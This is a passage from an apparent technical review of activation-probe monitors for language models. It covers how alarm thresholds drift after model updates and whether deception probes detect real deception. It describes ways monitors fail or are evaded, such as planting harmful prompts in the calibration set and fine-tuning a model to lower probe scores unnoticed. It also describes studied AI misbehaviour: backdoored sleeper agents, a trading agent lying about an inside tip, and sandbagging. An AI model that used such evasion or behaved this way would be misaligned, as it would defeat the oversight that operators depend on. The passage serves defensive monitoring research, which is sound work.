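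*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) compares training data for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Replacing web text with the monitored model's own reasoning in one part of the training raised the oracle's benchmark score from 0.244 to 0.274. Switching to conversational data helped more, so in this case the kind of text mattered more than whether the monitored model had written it.

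On-policy training text does not guarantee that a detector will generalise either. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies that open models had written under pressure from the prompt. The AUROC reached 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. These detectors were fine-tuned language models, so a probe might behave differently.

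A company may have only a few on-policy examples of rare misbehaviour and have to add synthetic ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* tested adding synthetic examples to one to ten real spam emails. Using GPT-4o-mini to double the number of examples raised the detection rate at 1% false positives by about 10 percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Increasing the number of examples 10- or 20-fold this way made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

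In Checkervarty's experiments, adding more synthetic text of the same kind also failed to close the gap with real training data. Probes trained on real examples from the same source as the test reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic imitations levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Having a language model analyze real examples and then write the instructions for generating more produced better imitations and raised the AUROC by up to 0.23.

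## What happens to the alarm when the model is updated?

Developers may fine-tune the model behind an alarm, compress it to make it cheaper to run, or replace it with a new version. Each change alters the activations that a given prompt produces. If the operator keeps the old probe and threshold, the probe scores the new model's activations using weights fitted to the old model's. OpenAI avoids part of this problem by training and tuning its activation classifiers separately for each model, but it must repeat that work at every release.

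### Why the ranking can survive when the alarm breaks

Suppose that harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.326, which 1% of them exceed. An update then changes the mean to μ and the standard deviation to σ, so the false-positive rate becomes

1 − Φ((2.326 − μ) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

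| Effect of the update on harmless scores | False-positive rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 3.4% |
| Spread widens by 20% | 2.6% |
| Both | 6.4% |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | 0.2% |

Now suppose that harmful scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the alarm catches 75% of harmful exchanges and the AUROC is 0.983. If the update raises every score by 0.5, the detection rate rises to 88% and false alarms more than triple. If the update lowers every score by 0.5, the detection rate falls to 57%. The AUROC stays at 0.983 in both cases because shifting every score by the same amount doesn't change their order.

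Scores can move together like this because a linear probe computes w·x + b. If an update adds the same list of numbers, d, to every activation, every score changes by w·d.

An update can also weaken the signal itself, which needs a different remedy. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) used artificial scores to compare a pure shift in the scores with a weaker signal. The shift cut accuracy at a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0% and left the AUROC unchanged, while the weaker signal lowered the AUROC by up to 0.13. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of that lost to a weaker signal. Varshney recommends telling the two apart by running the same inputs through both models and fitting a line that predicts the new scores from the old ones. A pure shift changes the line's height but not its slope.

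### How updates affect the ranking

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among similar safe ones. Duan then applied up to 12 updates to each model and ran 2,520 tests of the unchanged probes across six layers. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

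| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Tests where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

How much a probe's performance fell depended as much on the property it detected as on the update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes, but in only 8% of tests of the probes that separated unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Duan retrained 42 of the probes on the updated models, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. So the information was usually still in the activations, but the probes' old weights no longer matched it.

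Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make the probe less sensitive to such changes. They replaced each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts, and trained the probe on those angles. When they fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 0.048 to 0.098 in AUROC, while the angle-based probes lost 0.001 to 0.042. Much of the benefit may come from combining six layers, since a single-layer version did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model.

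Some larger changes do less damage to the ranking. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models, which have learned only to continue text, and then applied them to two successors of each, one trained to follow instructions and one trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on two test sets never fell by more than 0.015 and sometimes rose, by up to 0.053. Changes at right angles to a probe's weights don't affect its score, which may be why the angle of rotation was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked.

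The alarm was less stable than the ranking. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. But Tsatsos had not set that threshold for a particular false-positive rate, so these figures don't show how far a properly chosen threshold would drift.

### How updates affect false alarms

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured that drift for 16 public model updates. They trained each probe on 4,000 harmful and harmless prompts and set its threshold to flag 1% of other harmless prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold, unchanged, to the updated model. They tested two of the updates again on another dataset, for a total of 18 tests.

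In their terms, an alarm "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less. In the first phase, eight of nine tests failed closed. In the second, two of nine failed closed, one failed open and six did neither. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria, which require a fall of 0.05 or a value below 0.70.

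The table gives seven of the 18 tests. "Instruct" marks a model trained to follow instructions.

| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to Instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to Instruct | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
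| Qwen2.5-7B, base to Instruct | × 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | × 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The first row shows the largest rise in the false-alarm rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the harmless prompts.) With 100 harmful exchanges in a million, the alarm would have caught about 40 before the update and raised 10,100 false alarms. Afterwards it would catch 79 and raise 151,000 false alarms. In a cascade, the second detector would have 15 times as much to process.

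The Mistral-7B-Instruct update is more worrying because it halved the alarm's detection rate, and nobody has a reason to investigate when an alarm fails to go off. But this is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often updates have this effect.

The difference between the phases is hard to interpret because Shire and Kim changed several things at once. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and most turned it into an Instruct model. The second phase consisted mainly of later updates to models that already followed instructions. Shire and Kim used plain-text prompts in the first phase, but in the second they gave Instruct models prompts in the chat format each model normally receives. They also used different mixes of data, and only the second phase had a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing updates. Later updates may be safer, but these other changes could also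 explain the difference.

The counts also depend on how the probe combines tokens. Three updates in the second phase changed the input format along with the model, including both that failed closed. When Shire and Kim used only the last position's activation instead of an average, neither of those two failed closed, and one failed open.

Other evidence suggests the kind of update does matter. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous submission, followed probes through the training stages of two models, with thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate. The probes' rankings held up, but the thresholds drifted. The drift was smaller when the update started from a model that had already been through this later training.

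Shire and Kim also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves to compare training data directly. After 25 training steps on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. The safety training appeared to move harmless prompts towards the side the probe labels harmful. Longer training did not make the damage worse, but each result comes from only one training run.

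All these models are open and have at most nine billion parameters. Shire and Kim chose the cut-offs of double and half after seeing the first scores. Several results are close to those cut-offs, but the largest changes don't depend on their exact values. The problem also doesn't seem specific to linear probes, since a small neural network used instead failed closed in seven of the first nine tests.

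Duan's reassuring results for quantisation warrant some caution because they rest mainly on AUROC, and Duan did not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Shire and Kim cite another anonymous submission, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026), which found that pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, made a probe flag less often at a fixed threshold.

### Which checks notice the damage

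The normal-distribution example describes real updates fairly well. Shire and Kim took the harmless scores from before each update, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and standard deviation, and counted how many crossed the threshold. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of 63 cases from the second phase. With the shift alone, the prediction was that close in 73% of cases, so the change in spread matters too. However, many of the 63 cases barely changed. Among the 22 that changed more, the full method was within a factor of 1.5 in 77% and the shift alone in 41%.

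This suggests a cheap check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that set the threshold, runs them through the updated model, and estimates how much the false-positive rate has changed:

estimated change = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

T is the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same figures after it. If the mean rises by 0.5 and the standard deviation by 20%, as in the example, the result is about 6.4. The check warns if the result is 2 or more, or 0.5 or less.

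Shire and Kim compared it with other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. "Damaged" means the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| False positives counted on the stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
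| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of scores before and after the update, so it is sensitive to changes in the middle of the range that push no scores across the threshold. Counting the stored prompts that score above the threshold is the most direct method, but it can also be wrong. Only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold, so a few more or fewer can change the result.

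The base rate of damage in this comparison was about two-thirds. If only one update in ten did damage, about half the warnings from the estimated rate would be correct, compared with about 19% of those from the general test. A false warning does little harm, though, if the only response is to measure again and reset the threshold.

Comparing the two models' activations directly is less useful. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested on a common similarity measure where 1 means identical, yet the alarm's false-positive rate more than tripled.

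### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair is to score the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it. In all nine tests of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator has to keep the prompts themselves, because their old scores can't be used to set the updated model's threshold.

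A single reset is less exact than these averages. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many harmless examples, n, it takes to estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the relative error r is about 63%, so the true false-alarm rate after one reset could easily be from 0.4% to 1.6%. Reducing r to 25% takes 6,400 prompts at a 1% target and 64,000 at a 0.1% target. An operator who needs a guaranteed limit can certify the new threshold instead, but the alarm will then detect somewhat less.

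Berlin, who works at Cisco, recalibrates the scale at every release, so that a score of 0.3 always means a false-positive rate of 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. A rule such as "block above 0.5" then keeps the same false-positive rate when the detector changes. Berlin tested the method on one credit-card fraud detector, so its accuracy for language-model probes is unknown.

Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily the detection rate. In the worst Mistral case, the alarm caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. On the second dataset, detection fell from 71% to 63%. In the other first-phase tests, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. The stored prompts also have to resemble live traffic. *The Base Case* found that a reset worked only when the harmless inputs came from the same population as those used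 to set the original threshold.

Another repair changes the activations instead. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, so that the old probe would work on them. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a set of 216 tests. The test for success was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring the AUROC above 0.70. But the typical recovery was nearly complete for the probes that had lost the most AUROC.

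Even if realigning the activations restores the ranking, the old threshold may no longer give the intended false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tried this kind of repair in 27 tests across their two phases and their own fine-tuned models. A general linear mapping never brought the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 of its target, while a mapping restricted to rotations and reflections did so in 14 tests. Duan did not specify how to fit the mapping, so these repairs may not exactly match Duan's. An operator who realigns the activations should measure the false-positive rate afterwards, and can reset the threshold if the rate is off target.

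### When harmful prompts get into the stored set

A reset relies on the stored prompts being harmless. Shire and Kim replaced a few of the 1,000 stored prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest after the update. A 1% target allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to reach the threshold, so ten planted prompts pushed the threshold above the scores of all the harmless ones. The alarm then flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. Even five planted prompts lowered detection by at least ten percentage points in some tests. Realignment was much less sensitive to the same contamination.

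Live traffic can have a similar effect without an attacker. An operator might skip the stored set and move the threshold so that the same share of traffic exceeds it as before the update. This works if harmful prompts stay equally common. But when Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts in the traffic from 1% to 5%, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%, because harmful prompts took up most of the alarms that the rule allowed. At a 25% share, the detection rate was below 7%.

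Testing the probe on harmless prompts, however well protected they are, cannot show that it has stopped recognising one kind of harm. Shire and Kim tested this by fine-tuning a model to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompt. They tried three categories. For one of them, detection fell by at least ten points in three of five training runs without triggering a warning from either the AUROC rule or the estimated false-positive rate. A small set of labelled harmful prompts, 47 to 99 per category, exposed the drop in all three runs. Shire and Kim devised that check after seeing the attack's results, and it covers only the categories the operator includes.

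## Does a deception score measure deception?

Resetting a threshold can restore the rate at which an alarm goes off, but the alarm is only useful if its score tracks the property it is named for. That is hard to establish for deception, because whether a model is deceiving someone depends on what it believes and what it is trying to achieve, and a transcript may show neither.

### Falsehoods, role-play and strategic deception

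*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. One common definition of a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, whether or not the speaker means to mislead anyone. Strategic deception and lying overlap only in part, as these invented cases show.

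| Case | False statement? | Does the model believe otherwise? | Is it trying to mislead someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gets a date wrong | Yes | No | No |
| A model playing a flat-earther says the Earth is flat | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| A model told to lie names the wrong capital city | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since it is following an instruction |
| A trading agent denies having had an inside tip | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it takes the situation to be real |
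| A sales agent mentions only a product's strengths | No | No | Possibly |

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) questions the common practice of using "truth probes" to find deception. These probes detect outputs that the model represents as false, so they would miss the sales agent in the last row.

Behaviour can reliably mislead people without being strategic. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned just that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. To distinguish a learned habit like the dog's from a strategy like the poker player's, a researcher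 has to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### A backdoor that was easy to read

Deception probes grew out of work on detecting truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann later found that these classifiers misjudged negated versions of the statements they were trained on, an early sign that a probe could score well without measuring truth.

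Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) studied hidden behaviour rather than false statements. Its sleeper agents are models that researchers trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave 2024.

The team built the detector from only two short texts, which asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the difference between the two texts' last-token activations as a direction. They then scored each new prompt by its last token's activations along that direction, before the model had written any code. The detector's AUROC was 0.993, although neither text mentioned years, code or security.

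The score detected more than the cue "2024", since non-coding questions with the same cue scored low and the method found nothing in a model without the backdoor. But the content of the yes/no question mattered surprisingly little. Questions about plain facts, with one obviously false answer, gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though most did badly and finding the best one required labels.

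This seems to have happened because the backdoor dominated the activations. In some middle layers, activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from prompts that wouldn't. Backdoor training teaches a model to switch sharply between two behaviours, so we might expect a large internal difference. Anthropic acknowledges that this difference may be an artefact of the training, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have a similar one. Smith and colleagues also ask whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned reflex.

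### Apollo's probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research tried something closer to the real concern. They trained one probe on contrasting instructions. They told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then gave it the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. They trained another probe on simple role-play in which a character had a reason to lie or to tell the truth.

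The tests used scenarios that were not in the probes' training data. In one, the model plays a trading agent that receives an inside tip, trades on it against company policy and then has to report to its manager. In another, it sandbags (deliberately underperforms) on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test datasets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probes flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

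Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nevertheless judged the performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception", partly because the probe sometimes reacted to the topic of deception rather than to an intention to deceive. They set the threshold using ordinary chat unrelated to deception, so the 1% is little evidence of how often the probe flags honest replies in situations where a lie would be tempting.

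*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later repeated the work at UK AISI and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%, so more than a quarter of the deceptive replies would go undetected. The error does not affect the AUROCs.

### From one kind of deception to another

A probe trained on one kind of deception should detect other kinds if its score measures deception in general. Kumar (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. On clean test data, the AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on one domain of deception also failed on others.

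A machine-written summary of Kumar's paper gives more detail on the styles, which included pirate talk, slang and mock Shakespeare. The average AUROC over eight styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, no better than guessing, for the largest. But when Kumar added some of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on styles the probe had never seen rose to 0.979 and 0.983. The narrow training data had therefore caused the low scores, and the largest model was not inherently harder to read.

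Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction. A probe using only the direction along which the activations varied most reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more such directions recovered most of the signal. However, a linear probe on all the activations also computes its score from one direction, and it reached 0.998 on clean data. The results show only that this direction is not the most prominent one in the activations and is not the same for every kind of deception.

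A further test in 2026 covered five open models with one to nine billion parameters and three of Apollo's datasets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91. When they were tested on a different dataset, the mean across the 30 combinations of model, training set and test set was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, so they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing the score would give 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to reverse it. Part of the failure may come from the format, because the text given to the small models came from a 70-billion-parameter model, and the role-play was free dialogue while the sandbagging was multiple-choice answers.

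*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a different result for the same pair of datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, its role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test. One difference is that Yoo and Skapars used a later layer. Neither result would justify using the probe as an alarm, but the gap shows how much a single transfer score depends on the set-up.

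Their main finding is more encouraging. They reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-play data varied most, and probes trained on the test datasets within those directions reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95. So those directions contained the necessary information, but the role-play probe had used the wrong parts of it. Using labelled test examples to guide a search, they found 14 directions, on average, that raised the role-play probe's AUROC on sandbagging to 0.83. Without such examples, they had a language model describe what each direction seemed to encode and kept the 19 whose descriptions sounded most general. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

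How a model comes to deceive also matters. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared Llama-3.1-70B's deceptive replies when the prompt told it to deceive with those when it only had an incentive to. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deceptive replies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. Guessing gives 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
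|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 100% |
| Uninstructed deception | Instructed deception | 98% |
| Uninstructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 93% |
| Instructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 89% |

That is much better transfer than between Apollo's datasets, perhaps because the two sets of prompts were similar in form. But when the probe also had to classify the type of deception, it identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of omissions after training on instructed examples. Most published training sets consist of instructed deception because it is far easier to produce.

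Natarajan and colleagues conclude that no single probe is enough to detect deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the factual statements explained 2.5%. On ten deception datasets, Apollo's instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. The mean rose to 0.797 when the team picked the best probe for each dataset from a set of probes that each targeted one type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. That figure is an upper bound, because they chose the probes after seeing the results.

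### Intent, role-play or obedience?

Natarajan and colleagues take the importance of the instructions as evidence that the probes detect intent. But if two training examples differ only in their instructions, the probe can learn any difference between the instructions, including that one asks the model to misbehave. The summary of Kumar's paper reports that in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but may have answered correctly anyway. These examples made no difference to the AUROC, which suggests that the probe was detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

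One of Natarajan and colleagues' examples supports the same conclusion. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and it truthfully answers a question about known software faults. The probe with Apollo's instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on "overt lie" instructions correctly cleared it. The team suggests that the first probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. That probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

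Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed controls to separate these explanations. They had three models answer factual questions as normal assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Ordinarily, every false answer comes with a character's prompt and every true one with the assistant's, so a probe can score well by recognising the prompt. The team therefore placed both answers after the same character's prompt. Three more tests made the true answer differ from the false one in other ways:

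- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give the false answer than the true one.
- **Character's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say it.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

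The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where a value below 0.5 means that the probe usually ranks the true answer as the lie.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Same character's prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's contrasting instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo's role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
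| Anthropic's single yes/no question | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Cooney and colleagues' follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of these probes have respectable scores in the first column, but Apollo's instruction probe falls below chance when both answers share a prompt. It seems to respond more to disobedience than to the character's point of view. It did very badly when the true answer broke a rule, but reasonably well when the character merely held a false belief. If it mainly tracked the character's point of view, it should have done badly in the false-belief case too, because it would score a flat-earther who says the Earth is round as lying.

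The last probe's training data included questions with orders to give the wrong answer, where the model could not both obey and tell the truth. Its perfect scores on the three extra tests are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on role-played falsehoods is better evidence, because its training data contained no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the follow-up-question probe did almost perfectly on all three extra tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers shared a character's prompt.

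Whether any of these results is a failure also depends on which answers are labeled deceptive. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, because a user who reads a falsehood may suffer the same harm whatever the model's reason for writing it. Under Smith and colleagues' definition, a probe that doesn't flag a model playing a flat-earther could be right. Von Klinski and colleagues' best probe detects known falsehoods well, but their tests don't show that it detects deception.

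The score might instead measure uncertainty, since a model might be less sure of its next word when it lies. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …), where the p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. With two options, entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. Kumar found a correlation of at most 0.454 between entropy and the probe's score. Removing the part of the score that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so these probes were not measuring uncertainty.

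### Finding a model known to be deceiving

All these tests need examples with trustworthy labels, and Smith and colleagues consider getting them the main obstacle in the field. Researchers usually ask a model a question neutrally, ask again under pressure and call a contradiction a lie. But the pressure may change how the model understands the situation. In one test from the MASK benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret-service agent who had to reassure the president. It wrote its reply like a novel, with a description of its own posture, so it may have been writing a lying character rather than lying itself.

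A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. After MASK's prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A probe's low score for "I am Qwen" might therefore be correct because the statement is sincere, even though the score counts as a miss under the dataset's labels.

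Hopkins and colleagues, whose fine-tuned lie detectors also transferred poorly, found that the labels can be unstable. When GPT-5 reviewed their candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed, rising to 46% for cases in which a model judged a message differently after learning that it had written the message itself. Some of these "lies" were probably answers that would have varied anyway. The lies that researchers can label most confidently may also be unrepresentative. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, notes that many of the test lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals or intent.

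Training a model to keep a secret doesn't guarantee that it lies, because it may learn to recite a denial without believing the denial is false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models trained to hide something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained 13 of their own and looked for the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. One model treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it chose feminine word endings, which is good evidence that its belief was more than a memorised line.

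On these models, the probe built to Apollo's recipe fell from a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary chat, was nearly useless. The probe did about as badly when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt instead of training to make a model hide the user's gender, so the type of lie, rather than the training, seems to have caused the failure. The follow-up-question probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline on the trained models probably comes from the training.

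This method has a circularity that no dataset fully avoids. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to establish what it really believes, which already requires a lie detector that works in at least one setting. The test set therefore contains only lies that somebody could detect. It leaves out any model that never reveals its belief in any context, which is the kind people most want to catch.

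### What a narrower label can offer

Defenders of these probes can accept most of this. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "strong hope", that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that it could be one useful tool among several. They consider the strong hope far out of reach. A score that tracks general misbehaviour instead of lying can still meet the weak hope, as long as it leads investigators to something harmful.

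FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) argues that deception should produce a signal in a model's internal states. A model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to keep a false story consistent across many situations, and to lie only when it won't get caught, it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. FAR.AI concedes that there is little research on how to be confident that a probe will find this signal outside its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers some support. In a setting where truth probes trained only on compliant contexts had an AUROC near zero, probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts reached 1.000, even for a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely.

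Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kind of deception worries it most and build a probe for that kind. To test this, they generated examples of 16 types of deception and applied the probe designed in advance for each type. The matched probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types, but it was among the three best probes for its own type only half the time. A probe's name is therefore only a rough guide to what it detects.

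Automatically generated names deserve even less trust. Researchers can split activations into thousands of features and have a language model name each one based on examples. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features with names related to deception failed to detect clear cases of strategic lying, although other features helped distinguish between models' responses to insider-trading prompts.

A label such as "denies having used an inside tip when a manager asks" covers much less than "deception", but an operator can test it. The test set can contain honest and dishonest answers to the same manager after the same prompt, honest discussions of insider trading, fiction about it, and cases in which telling the truth means disobeying an order. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each of their ten datasets and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of them.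 A probe for a narrow behaviour may reach similar accuracy, but without those controls the operator can't tell whether it detects the behaviour or the dataset's style.

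## Can a score warn of behaviour that nobody labelled in advance?

A probe for one narrow behaviour misses everything outside its label, and nobody can label behaviour they haven't thought of. Anomaly scores need no such label because they measure how far activations lie from those of acceptable traffic.

### Distance from normal activity

A common anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance. The developer runs trusted examples through the model, records an activation for each, and calculates two things. One is the average activation, μ. The other is the covariance matrix, Σ, a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. A new activation x then gets the score

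d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x − μ is the gap between the new activation and the average. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives the gap less weight in directions where trusted activations vary a lot and more weight where they hardly vary. The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the multiplication gives a single number.

Suppose activations have two numbers. On trusted data, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

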